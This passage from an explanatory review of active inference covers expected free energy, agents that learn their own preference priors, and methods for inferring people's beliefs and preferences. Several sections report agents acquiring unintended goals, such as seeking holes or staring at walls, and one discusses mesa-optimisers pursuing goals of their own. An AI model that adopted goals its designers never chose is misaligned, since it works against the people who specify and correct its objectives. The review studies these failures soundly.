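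Wei found that the information gain term in the standard method partly makes up for the shortcoming of fixed sequences. The phone call has an information gain of 0.69 nats, so the agent has a reason to make it even though its planning ignores what it could do with the answer. After the call, the agent updates its beliefs, plans again and goes to the open shop.

Wei turned this into a bound on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy. For an agent that plans with fixed action sequences and has no information bonus, part of the bound grows with the square of the planning horizon. Adding the bonus subtracts a term proportional to the horizon. This improves the worst-case guarantee, but doesn't show that the agent does better in any particular environment. The proof assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, which is impossible with fewer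 than eight hidden states. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative.

The information-gain bonus can also do harm, because an agent may keep collecting information when it should be working on its task. The designer can control the balance by multiplying the log preferences by a factor λ, which reduces the relative weight of information gain to 1/λ, but the right value depends on the environment. The balance is harder to set in sophisticated inference, which already accounts for how future observations will help the agent and then adds the bonus as well, so the agent may gather too much information.

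### Soft, hard and shaped goals

In late 2025, Torresan and colleagues tested the effects of different preference priors. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see which square they were in, but had to learn where each move led. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six ended at the goal.

The researchers compared four kinds of preference prior. A hard prior put nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft one spread it according to distance from the goal. Either could be fixed, with the same final goal at every step, or shaped, with a different intermediate goal for each step. Ten agents with each kind of prior played 200 episodes.

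| Preference prior | How often agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All agents, in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Most episodes, with occasional failures even late in training |
| Soft, fixed | At least 60% of agents in most later episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
| Hard, fixed | Similar, with a smaller drop around episode 50 but slightly fewer successes overall |

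Shaping made the biggest difference, unsurprisingly, since it specifies which route to take. But agents with shaped goals also learned less about the grid. The agents with fixed goals made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked. Whether the fixed goals were soft or hard made little difference, with agents at the goal 15% and 14.2% of the time, respectively.

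The most worrying finding is that agents with fixed goals came to score some failing plans, which they had rarely tried, as less risky than successful ones. When an agent is uncertain where a plan leads, it spreads its predictions over many squares. A spread-out prediction is closer to a concentrated preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prior gives the goal a probability of 0.9 and shares the rest equally among the other eight squares. A familiar plan that spends three steps on other squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of about 13.3 nats. If the agent gives all nine squares equal probability at every step of an untried plan, that plan's total risk is only about 6.8 nats, so the agent's ignorance makes it look better than the plan that works.

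The damage was limited in these experiments, partly because variational free energy also enters into the choice of plan, and it counted against the unfamiliar plans. The agents also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, so one badly scored plan rarely determined the move. Torresan and colleagues point out that the effect even encourages exploration. But trying an unfamiliar plan only wastes a few moves in a small grid, while in a hospital it could do much more harm, so the effect counts against the claim that expected free energy makes agents cautious.

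Torresan and colleagues compare hard and soft goals to sparse and dense rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping. The designer still has to specify the goal correctly when it is part of the world model.

### Does the score follow from the theory?

Many researchers present expected free energy as a consequence of the theory behind active inference. They usually argue that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to go on minimising it, so it should choose the plans with the lowest future free energy, averaged over the observations it might make. If this is right, curiosity comes from the same principle as perception, and nobody has to add it by hand.

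Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, carried out the averaging and got a different formula. They call the result the free energy of the future:

$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would hold after making the future observation, as variational free energy does. Expected free energy uses the belief the agent holds beforehand. Because of this difference, expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy includes the drive to explore "by construction".

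They go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because the penalty on complexity in perception becomes a penalty on information gain when averaged over the future. Whether it does depends on how one splits up the formula. With exact inference and the joint preferences used in the first reading of expected free energy, the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. An agent that minimised it would maximise expected utility and would neither seek nor avoid information for its own sake. In either case, the agent gets no bonus for exploring.

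In the heating example, the "expected surprise" column gives the free energy of the future. Certain success ranks first on that measure, so the agent prefers the 0.8 plan only because of the disputed term.

Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, found that the usual derivation relies on two approximations. One treats the agent's future beliefs as if the observation would not change them. The other replaces the model's joint distribution with the agent's predicted posterior multiplied by its preferences over observations. Together, they imply that observations carry no information about states, so the information gain, the term the derivation is supposed to explain, would be zero. This seems a decisive objection to that derivation, though not necessarily to the score.

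Both critiques offer replacements. Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers. Unlike expected free energy, it doesn't penalise ambiguity. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses it to derive a drive to gain information about both the state of the world and the parameters of the agent's model. Kenny proposes a single divergence for perception and action, with an algorithm that is guaranteed to lower it at every update, but leaves testing its practical usefulness to future experiments.

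These replacements have clearer foundations, but they rank the three plans the same way. When outcomes are fully observed, both reduce to the same risk as before, so the agent still passes up the plan that is certain to succeed. This ranking comes from matching a distribution, however the matching is justified.

Defenders of expected free energy have replied by deriving it from physics. In this account, an agent is a system that tends to stay within a characteristic range of states, and its preferences describe that range. Millidge and colleagues object that one must then explain why the agent should minimise the physical quantity the derivation starts from. Wei considers expected free energy well grounded in the physics, but notes that the derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations are equally unpredictable. Nobody has established that this assumption holds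 in real environments.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examined whether one definition could produce all four formulas in common use. One starting point did, but nobody had justified it, and it restricts what the agent can prefer. For example, if a thermometer reads "warm" in at most 90% of cases, no beliefs about the room can make warm readings 99% probable, so the agent can't have a preference that gives them that probability. The other starting point has a justification but yields only two of the formulas, and not the one with utility and information gain. The published version of the paper adds that others have proposed a unification based on the physics, but for the special case of systems without random fluctuations.

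A more practical defence is to judge the score by the behaviour it produces. Wei's analysis does this and gives a good reason for an information bonus when an agent plans with fixed sequences of actions and has something useful to find out. That reason doesn't apply to the heating example, where the agent learns only whether an unreliable heater happened to work. A designer who accepts this defence should therefore make the preferences sharp enough that the bonus can't outweigh an outcome people care about.

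## What happens when an agent learns its own preferences from experience?

Torresan and colleagues set their agents' preference priors by hand and left learned preferences to future research. A few researchers have tried letting the agent learn these priors itself by counting the outcomes it encounters. These agents behave purposefully, but their goals depend on their early experience, and some are goals no designer would have chosen.

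### Counting outcomes

An agent that learns its preferences starts out uncertain about its own preference prior. It represents this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The Dirichlet needs one positive number for each outcome, and these numbers work like counts. If outcome *i* has the count *c*<sub>*i*</sub>, its average preferred probability is

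$$\mathbb{E}[C(o_i)] = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Each time the agent observes an outcome, it adds 1 to that outcome's count, or another fixed amount if the designer wants faster or slower learning. A statistician could use the same rule to estimate how often a loaded die lands on each side.

Suppose an agent moves around a frozen lake where it can be on ice, in a hole or at a goal. It starts with a count of 1 for each, so its mean preference for each is one third. After eight visits to a hole, the counts are 1, 9 and 1, and the mean preference for holes is 9/11, or about 0.82.

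These preferences affect the agent's plans. If the agent can see where it is and knows where each plan leads, the risk of a plan is the negative logarithm of the outcome's preferred probability. After eight visits, a plan that leads to the hole has a risk of 0.20 nats, and one that leads to the goal has a risk of 2.40 nats.

| Visits to the hole | Mean preference for holes | Hole's advantage over the goal (nats) | Visits to the goal needed to reverse the ranking |
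|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 9 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 4.39 | 81 |

After a single visit, the hole ranks highest in the agent's preferences. An agent that always followed the best-scoring plan and had no curiosity would go back every time.

An agent that picked outcomes at random, in proportion to its preferences, would be less stuck, but its preferences would still depend heavily on early luck. Its counts would behave like Pólya's urn, a standard probability problem in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. If the only outcomes are the hole and the goal, each with a starting count of 1, the share of visits to the hole eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

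The agent's counts of past outcomes influence which outcomes it meets next, and there is no true preference for them to approach. A statistician counting die rolls doesn't have this problem, because the counts don't affect the rolls and they approach the die's true probabilities.

### From falling into holes to seeking them

In 2019 Sajid and colleagues tried this on a nine-square version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a lake to fetch a Frisbee. One square holds the Frisbee, another is a hole, and the agent cannot leave either. With a hand-set preference for the Frisbee, the agent averaged 99.88 points out of 100 when the layout stayed the same. With flat preferences that it could not update, it averaged 50.03, ending up in the hole about as often as at the Frisbee. Curiosity gave it no reason to prefer either, since finding one reveals where the other is.

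They then removed all preferences and let the agent learn in three different ways. One agent learned only how squares produce observations, and it kept exploring along new routes. Another learned only its preferences, and it came to prefer whatever it encountered repeatedly. In some trials this was the hole, which it had met first and kept ending up in, and in others it was the Frisbee, which it kept getting.

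When the agent learned both things at once, every square attracted it at first because it was unfamiliar. After five trials the agent went straight to the hole. Once the counts had grown, this accidental preference outweighed the curiosity built into expected free energy, which might otherwise have led the agent away from it.

Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes", though all that happened is that one count grew faster than the others. They defend the result by arguing that an active inference agent succeeds if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours, which a hole-seeker does. They also accept that such ulterior motives are clearly undesirable for anyone with a particular goal in mind. This concession seems to matter more than the defence, because a hole-seeker and a Frisbee-seeker both pass the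 consistency test, so the test can't help a designer who wants the agent to seek the Frisbee.

### Pepper

Two years later, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) scaled the method up with neural networks in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. They trained a world model, then froze it so that any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. Their preference learning mechanism, Pepper, runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent uses expected free energy to choose an action at each time step, and stores what happens. The outer loop runs once per episode and adds the stored experience to the Dirichlet counts, which then guide the next episode.

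One version of Pepper learned preferences over the hidden states of its world model, which it sorted into 64 categories. Another learned preferences over a reward signal with only four categories, which it treated like any other observation. The researchers ran ten agents for 50 episodes on a lake of 16 × 16 squares. The map stayed the same in some runs and changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step, in others. They measured exploration by how far apart an agent's paths were in different episodes.

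On the fixed map, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small patch of the lake. They kept seeing the same things, so their preferences became increasingly precise. When the map changed, the agents kept encountering new states, so their counts spread out and they went on exploring. Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents form confident preferences in a stable world but keep exploring in a changing one.

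The results are more complicated than this. Exploration peaked when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, the agents went back to satisfying their preferences and headed straight for one of two favourite places, depending on where they started. The agents that learned preferences over rewards became confident in their preferences at every rate of change, and they mostly preferred neutral squares because most of the map was neutral.

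Preference uncertainty is also not the only possible cause of the exploration. Agents that could not learn preferences also explored more when the map changed. The agents on changing maps started each episode somewhere new, while those on the fixed map always started in the same place, and this alone would push their paths apart. The comparison between different rates of change is fairer, and it shows the rise and fall.

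Three more agents were tested in TileWorld, a small three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. They saw the room as 32 × 32 pixel images, and the floor kept changing. Both versions of Pepper developed a strong preference for looking at grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall stayed there. The researchers attributed this to how fast the counts for grey walls grew, the small number of states, and a world model that predicted the room well. A better world model did not give the agent better preferences, and may have made it easier for the agent to settle for the wall.

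Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function, a designer loses the one clear way to control what the agent does. They say Pepper would be unsuitable for self-driving cars, for example, unless someone first established precise preferences under supervision.

### Stable values and good ones

Some researchers see it as an advantage that learned preferences reinforce themselves. *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), by Safron and colleagues, proposes that repeated policy selection and preference learning could give an artificial agent something like a personality. The agent's actions lead to experiences that shape its preferences, and it then tends to choose similar actions. Over time this could produce "value cores", relatively stable states that the agent tries to return to in its planning and behaviour.

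The title refers to two problems in AI safety. Outer alignment means specifying an objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue that objective. Researchers who work on inner alignment worry about mesa-optimisers, learned systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own. Safron and colleagues suggest that these might be an opportunity, because one could cultivate a system whose deep hierarchy of goals stays aligned with individual and shared values. They also argue that intelligence and values are entangled in active inference agents, which could help avoid the dangerous combination of high intelligence and values incompatible with human ones.

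The stability is plausible because the arithmetic above produces it in a few lines. Alignment is much harder to get from the same mechanism, since a preference for holes is also a self-reinforcing state that the agent tries to return to. The 2019 agents also pose a problem for the claim about entanglement, because the same algorithm in the same kind of lake produced opposite preferences. Richer agents that model other people might differ, but the difference would then come from modelling people, and someone would still have to show that this makes the agent care about them.

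The basic weakness of the counting rule is that it turns what the agent experiences into what the agent prefers. Anyone who controls an agent's early experience therefore has a lot of control over its values. For example, an engineer who happens to start the first eight episodes beside a hole shapes the agent's values without noticing.

### Preferences that experience cannot change

One remedy is to fix some preferences and let the agent learn the rest. Animals are similar, in that they acquire many tastes but don't have to learn to dislike suffocating. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) divides the preference prior in this way. A fixed part covers what the agent needs to survive. A learned part, the "self-prior", covers sensations that can vary without threatening the agent's survival, and follows how often the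 agent has had them in the past.

In one simulation, an agent gets used to the feel of its own arm, and then a sticker appears on it. The sticker is improbable under the self-prior, so the agent reaches for it with its other hand, without any reward for doing so. The researchers offer this as a model of how infants begin to act on purpose, and it demonstrates well that familiarity alone can produce a goal. But the same mechanism would presumably also make the agent reach for a bandage, which it should leave alone. The researchers' simpler, discrete model also contained only learned preferences, so it doesn't show whether fixed preferences would restrain them.

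A rough calculation suggests that the stronger an agent's fixed preferences are, the more experience it takes for learned preferences to cancel them. Kim and colleagues treat the two as independent, so their logarithms add. Suppose a fixed dislike of injury favours the goal over the hole by 0.9 to 0.1, a gap of 2.20 nats. A learned preference for the look of the hole would cancel that gap after eight visits. The hand-set preferences in the 2019 FrozenLake experiments had a gap of 8 nats, which would take about 2,980 visits to cancel. An agent with such a strong dislike would rarely make those visits by choice, though somebody else could put it in the hole.

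Strong fixed preferences also affect what an agent later learns. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) studied simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger. Giving one need more weight seemed to overcommit the agent to it, which helped when the agent was failing but otherwise did harm. The agent then visited a narrower range of bodily states and learned about the others less often. Fixed preferences also protect only what the designer thought to list, so the designer is back to writing goals by hand, the problem that learning was supposed to solve.

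### Stronger priors and forgetting

A designer can also start with unequal counts. If the goal begins with a count of 1,000 and the hole with 1, a few early accidents hardly change the agent's preferences. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) reports that in ordinary model learning, agents that start with flat priors struggle to build coherent models, which gives some support to this approach. But a large starting count also makes a mistaken preference harder to correct. In 2019 Sajid and colleagues saw a similar problem in a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent that counted evidence about where the reward was. Each time they swapped the goal and the hole, the agent took longer to recover, because it had more old counts to overcome.

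Their active inference agent recovered after a single episode because its model included a hidden context representing the current layout. A hierarchical prior could do something similar for preferences. The agent would hold several sets of preferences and infer which one applied, so it could switch without unlearning anything. The designer would still have to supply the sets or let the agent learn them by counting, which would bring back the same difficulty one level up.

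Forgetting makes preferences easier to correct. In a further test, Pepper agents discarded their old preferences every five episodes. On the fixed map, one agent slowly gave up its favourite category of state for another, and the agents generally kept exploring. However, an agent that loses a preference for holes this easily would also lose a preference for Frisbees. Whoever shaped its last five episodes then controls its values, rather than whoever shaped its early experience.

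### Choosing what the agent experiences

The most direct response is to give the agent good early experiences. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) discusses a related method in which agents model what they usually observe and act to keep observing it. If an agent can preserve the conditions it starts in, those conditions can give it a workable way to maintain itself. An agent whose early experience consists of safe and useful outcomes might learn to preserve them. Shin and colleagues' method goes further by learning preferences from expert behaviour, so someone competent has already selected the experiences the agent learns from.

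Learning preferences from experience could work well in a small, controlled setting. But somebody has to decide which experiences are good, and so must already know a lot about the values in question. The method also requires that how often an outcome occurs be a reasonable guide to how much people want it, which it often isn't. For example, a nurse on a fever ward spends most of the day with people who have high temperatures, so an agent that counted the outcomes around her would come to prefer fevers. To learn that she wants her patients to recover, it would need a model of why she is there.

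## Can an agent learn what someone believes and wants at the same time?

The nurse on the fever ward acts on what she believes about her patients. If a laboratory mixes up two samples and she gives someone the wrong antibiotic as a result, a learner that ignores her beliefs will infer that she wanted to give the wrong one. To learn what she wants, it also has to infer what she believed. Bayesian inference can estimate both at once, but the same action often fits several combinations of belief and preference, and then the learner has to rely on its prior.

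### The wrong café

The walk to the far café looked like strong evidence that the person wanted coffee because the learner assumed she knew what each café sold. But she might have the cafés mixed up and think the near one sells coffee and the far one sells tea. The table uses the same numbers as before, with β = 1, but the values are based on her beliefs.

| Her favourite | Her belief about the cafés | Value of near café to her | Value of far café to her | Chance she walks to the far café |
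|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Correct | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Coffee | Mixed up | 2 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Tea | Correct | 2 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Tea | Mixed up | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

A tea lover who has the cafés mixed up walks to the far one with the same probability, 0.73, as a coffee lover who knows which is which, so the learner has only its prior to tell these two explanations apart. If it expects one person in ten to mix up the cafés, the posterior probability that the walker prefers coffee is 0.85, compared with 0.94 when it assumed she knew which was which. If it expects half of all people to mix them up, the probability stays at 0.5 and the learner learns nothing about her taste from the walk.

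The learner can find out more from what she does on arrival, when she sees that the far café sells coffee. Suppose going back to the near café subtracts another 1. A tea lover turns back with probability 0.73, and a coffee lover with probability 0.05. If she does turn back, a learner that expects one mix-up in ten raises its probability that she is a tea lover from 0.15 to 0.73, and its probability that she had the cafés mixed up from 0.10 to 0.46.

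The same action can also come from a mild desire and a confident belief that it will succeed, or from a strong desire despite doubt. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open. He may also have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may just be heading for the night drop box. The walk alone fits all three explanations, so an observer needs context to choose between them.

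### The missing food truck

Baker and colleagues tested whether people make such joint inferences by showing them animations of a hungry student on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

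The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by inverting a chain of causes. The student's surroundings *s* determine what he sees, *o*. What he sees changes his earlier belief *b*<sub>0</sub> into a new one, *b*<sub>1</sub>. He then chooses an action *a* that suits his new belief and his rewards *R*, following the noisy-rationality rule. For a single action, the posterior is

$$P(b_0,b_1,R,o,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1,R)\;P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\;P(o \mid s)\;P(b_0,R,s)$$

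The last factor is the prior over what the student believed at the start, what he wants and how the trucks are parked. In most of the animations the observer can see the trucks, so *s* is known and the observer is uncertain only about the student's beliefs and desires.

Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was behind the building when he set out. Of the 78 animations, the researchers analysed the 54 that showed a complete path, because many viewers found the others confusing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reported a fuller analysis of 73 animations, leaving out five in which the student's route made no sense under any belief. Both studies started from 78 animations and 16 viewers, so they may not be independent. The table gives the correlations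 between each model's estimates and people's average ratings.

| Model | Preferences, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Preferences, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Student never updates his beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Walking costs the student nothing | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based on movement alone | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

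The comparison between the first two rows matters most for value learning. The model that assumes the student is fully informed does badly at inferring his beliefs, as expected, but it also does worse at inferring his preferences, so a learner interested only in what someone wants still has to model what they believe.

The correlations of about 0.9 for preferences make the full model look more precise than it is. Most of the agreement comes from differences between seven broad types of animation, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first. Within a type, the model's preference estimates had almost no relation to people's ratings, though those ratings hardly varied. The simple movement rule matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but it needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters.

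The results of a second experiment in 2017 are harder to explain with a simple rule. Baker and colleagues told viewers which of three food carts the agent liked best, but hid the carts and asked where each one was. Either or both of the agent's two favourite carts could also be closed, which made 24 possible arrangements. Viewers had to work out what the agent had seen from the route it took. Their answers correlated with the full model's at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model of a fully informed agent and 0.61 for a movement rule with 48 fitted weights. So the same kind of model can also learn about the world from people's behaviour, if it is given their preferences.

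Like the maze experiments, these studies compare the model with human observers, not with what a real student believed and wanted.

### Fitting a whole agent to data

Inverse rational control is a method based on the idea that an animal that performs badly may be acting sensibly on a wrong model of the world. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) uses two sets of numbers. The first describes how the world works, which the experimenter knows. The second describes how the animal assumes the world works and what it finds rewarding, and the method estimates these together.

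The experimenter can't see what the animal perceives, so the method has to infer it. It first trains neural networks on tasks drawn from the whole range of possible assumptions and rewards. The networks can then supply a good action for any combination, which avoids solving a separate planning problem for each hypothesis, the step that makes Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning so computationally demanding. Next, the method simulates what the animal might have perceived on each trial and adjusts its estimates of the animal's assumptions and rewards to make the recorded actions more probable. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates converge.

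Kwon and colleagues tested this on a task in which a "firefly" blinks briefly on a featureless plain and the agent must stop near where it appeared. The agent must judge its position from the apparent motion of the ground, so if it misjudges its speed, it will stop in the wrong place. From 500 attempts, the method closely recovered the agent's assumptions and rewards. But the agents were simulated and followed exactly the kind of rule that the method assumes. The method also gives only a single best estimate, which doesn't show whether a very different pair of beliefs and rewards would fit nearly as well.

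Real drivers provide a harder test. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, used drone recordings of a Chinese highway. They kept only the cars that followed another car without changing lanes, which left 1,254 trajectories averaging 14 seconds. Their model has beliefs about how traffic behaves and a preference prior over traffic situations, and they fitted both to the drivers' acceleration and braking.

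The café problem arises in this fitting too. A driver who stays close to the car in front may like a small gap, or may expect the gap to grow. We can't tell these drivers apart from their recorded accelerations, and Wei and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences could fit the data equally well. Some combinations include absurd beliefs about traffic, which can make the model crash or do nothing when it has to drive. As a partial remedy, the researchers added a prior that favours beliefs that accurately predict the recorded traffic.

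The fitted preferences look sensible. The model most prefers a gap of about 18 metres that is neither growing nor shrinking. Wei and colleagues report that the model matched the neural networks in three of four evaluations, although their detailed results are more mixed. In predicting drivers' next actions, it beat both networks on familiar lanes and tied with them on new ones. When driving in simulation, it followed the human drivers' paths more closely than one network but less closely than the other on both sets of lanes. It also collided with the car in front more often than the better network on familiar lanes, and its collision rate varied a lot between training runs.

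Separating beliefs from preferences helped the researchers investigate a crash. The model began to brake, but its beliefs stopped tracking the danger because the training data contained no crashes. Replacing its learned beliefs about traffic with simple physics, while keeping its preferences, eliminated all the collisions in those tests. There is no obvious way to make such a repair in a standard neural network.

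In many cases, however, the repaired model strayed much further from the human paths. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the physics model, which did not allow for unpredictable behaviour by the car in front. The repair also shows why beliefs and preferences have to be separated correctly. If the original fit had mistaken a belief about traffic for a preference for small gaps, correcting the beliefs would have left that preference in place.

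### How well informed should the learner assume people are?

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the accuracy prior in its own right. Their method estimates an expert's rewards together with the expert's model of the world, *P̂*, and gives each candidate θ a prior of

$$P(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_t \ln \hat P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

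The sum measures how well the candidate world model predicts what happened after each recorded action. The factor λ sets how accurate the learner assumes the expert's model to be. At λ = 0, a badly mistaken expert has the same prior probability as a well-informed one.

In the café example, suppose the learner has seen the far café sell coffee ten times. A person with correct beliefs would have given each sale a probability of 0.9, and a person with the cafés mixed up would have given it 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the prior favours correct beliefs by 9 to 1, as in the one-in-ten case above. After seeing the person walk to the far café, the learner then puts the probability that they want coffee at 0.85. With λ = 0, that probability is 0.5. With λ = 1, the prior favours correct beliefs by more than three billion to one, and the probability is back at 0.94.

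The prior therefore settles the question by assumption. A learner with a high λ will confidently infer a taste for coffee from a mixed-up tea lover's walk. In the driving study, the researchers tried three values of λ and kept the one that best balanced accurate beliefs about traffic with accurate predictions of the drivers' behavior. This is a reasonable way to build a driving model, but it doesn't show how much drivers know.

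Wei and colleagues found an unexpected benefit of a high λ, which is that the learner's own behaviour becomes more robust. When the world model has to predict the data accurately, the quantity that the method maximises comes close to

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[R_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big]$$

The first term is the expert's total discounted reward in the real world. The second is the expected value of the learner's own policy, starting from *s*<sub>0</sub> in the estimated world. The method adjusts the rewards and the world model together to make the difference as large as possible. The world model can hardly change where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere the method can increase the difference by changing the model so that the learner's plans turn out badly. The learner therefore expects bad outcomes in situations it has no data about, which gives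 it a reason to avoid them.

A low λ has the opposite effect, because the method can then explain the expert's choices by an overoptimistic view of the world. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, the expert walked to one corner and diagonal moves were impossible. With λ = 0.001, the learner's model of the world contained many diagonal shortcuts towards the goal and placed high rewards well away from it. Raising λ to 0.5 or 10 reduced both errors, but even then the learner assigned only about 0.4 of the target probability to the true corner, which should have had all of it.

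Wei and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the learner's performance can fall short of the expert's. In this bound, the effect of errors in imitating the expert's choices grows in proportion to the planning horizon, while the effect of errors in the world model grows with the square of the horizon. This is a good reason to insist on an accurate world model when the goal is good performance.

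They then tested two versions of the method in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using three simulated robots with three sets of background data each and ten expert demonstrations per test. Their algorithms beat the earlier ones in six of the nine settings and came close to the best in two. In the remaining setting, an earlier method did clearly better, probably because the data covered little of the expert's behaviour and planning for the worst made the learner too cautious. The version that generally scored higher was less stable, swinging between nearly optimal and mediocre performance during training.

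These experts performed well in their simulated worlds, so it was safe to assume that they understood those worlds. "Robust" here means able to cope with limited data, not with mistaken people. Wei and colleagues leave it to future work to find priors that suit biased human demonstrators.

### Assuming that other people are like oneself

A simpler approach is to assume that the other person has the same model of the world as the learner. An active inference agent can then use the complete model it already has of itself, and infer only which preferences would have led it to do what the other person did. A very high λ amounts to nearly the same assumption, since the learner builds its own world model from the same data.

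Shin and colleagues' method of learning a preference prior from experts relies on a similar shortcut. A neural network is trained on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations to predict what an expert would see next. The learner uses this prediction as its preference prior and combines it with a world model it learns itself, without estimating what the expert believed.

This worked well on simple control problems. In the mountain-car task, where the car first has to back away from the hill, the learned preferences did much better than a fixed preference for the hilltop. The method also outperformed a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks where the researchers compared them. Copying the expert's actions did about as well as the method on one of these tasks and better on the other. The shortcut did no harm here because the expert and the learner faced the same simulated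 world and received the same observations.

Assuming that a person knows what the learner knows fails when the two have different information. Suppose a sign on the corner swaps two cafés, so that newcomers who love tea walk to the far one, which actually serves coffee. A learner that knows the true menus, and assumes the newcomers do too, will become more confident with each one that newcomers love coffee. A method that learns preferences from what people see next would also learn a preference for the coffee counter. The food-truck studies come closest to testing this assumption directly. One of their models assumes that the student knows everything the observer knows, and its estimates of his beliefs had almost no relation to people's judgements.

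An agent can also misjudge what people want if it assumes they perceive everything it does. If a car with radar assumes that a human driver can see equally well in fog, it will mistake late braking for a love of risk. The driving researchers partly avoided this by giving their model a measure of how quickly the car in front appears to grow, which a person can perceive. Differences in ability matter too. For example, someone may take the lift up one floor because of a bad knee rather than a dislike of exercise.

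The shortcut is a sensible starting point when the learner knows nothing else about a person. But it should be a prior that the person's behaviour can overturn, which a moderate λ allows. When a person turns back from the far café, a learner that never considers that she might have been mistaken can only treat her walk as noise.

### Emotions, animals and AI agents

Emotion may be another source of evidence. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) adds two emotional signals to a model that already handles oncoming traffic and intersections. Valence compares how well things are going with how well the driver expected them to go. Arousal measures uncertainty about whether a collision is coming. Schumann and colleagues first considered basing arousal on uncertainty about other cars' positions, but distant cars would then have caused more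 arousal than one about to hit the driver.

Schumann and colleagues ran 128 simulations in each of two scenarios, with the other driver obeying the rules in half of them. When the other driver ignored a "give way" sign, the simulated driver's valence fell and its arousal rose until it braked. They report that these signals match emotional patterns found in similar situations. They didn't try to infer a real driver's beliefs from emotions, but it would be worth trying. If someone looks disappointed to find coffee at the far café, we can learn something from her disappointment about what she believed or wanted that we couldn't learn from her walk.

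Other researchers avoid separating beliefs from preferences. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) reconstructs an animal's decision process from its behaviour, as a small set of internal states that respond to what the animal senses and determine what it does. The method recovered the behaviour of synthetic agents exactly, and the researchers also applied it to rats and mice. It needs no prior knowledge of the animal's environment or internal workings. However, a model that predicts an animal's behaviour doesn't by itself show which internal states represent wants, and a learner that intends to help needs to know that.

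The same methods could in principle apply to AI agents. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues propose borrowing a technique from psychiatry, in which researchers fit a model to a patient's behaviour and look for the settings that explain the symptoms. Their demonstration uses a simulated agent in a small maze with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and a cue that helps the agent tell which is which. They changed parts of the agent's model and measured how much its actions could influence what it expected to observe. This measure separated agents with no, some and high agency. But they wrote the agent's beliefs and preferences themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show that researchers could infer an existing AI system's beliefs and preferences from its behaviour.

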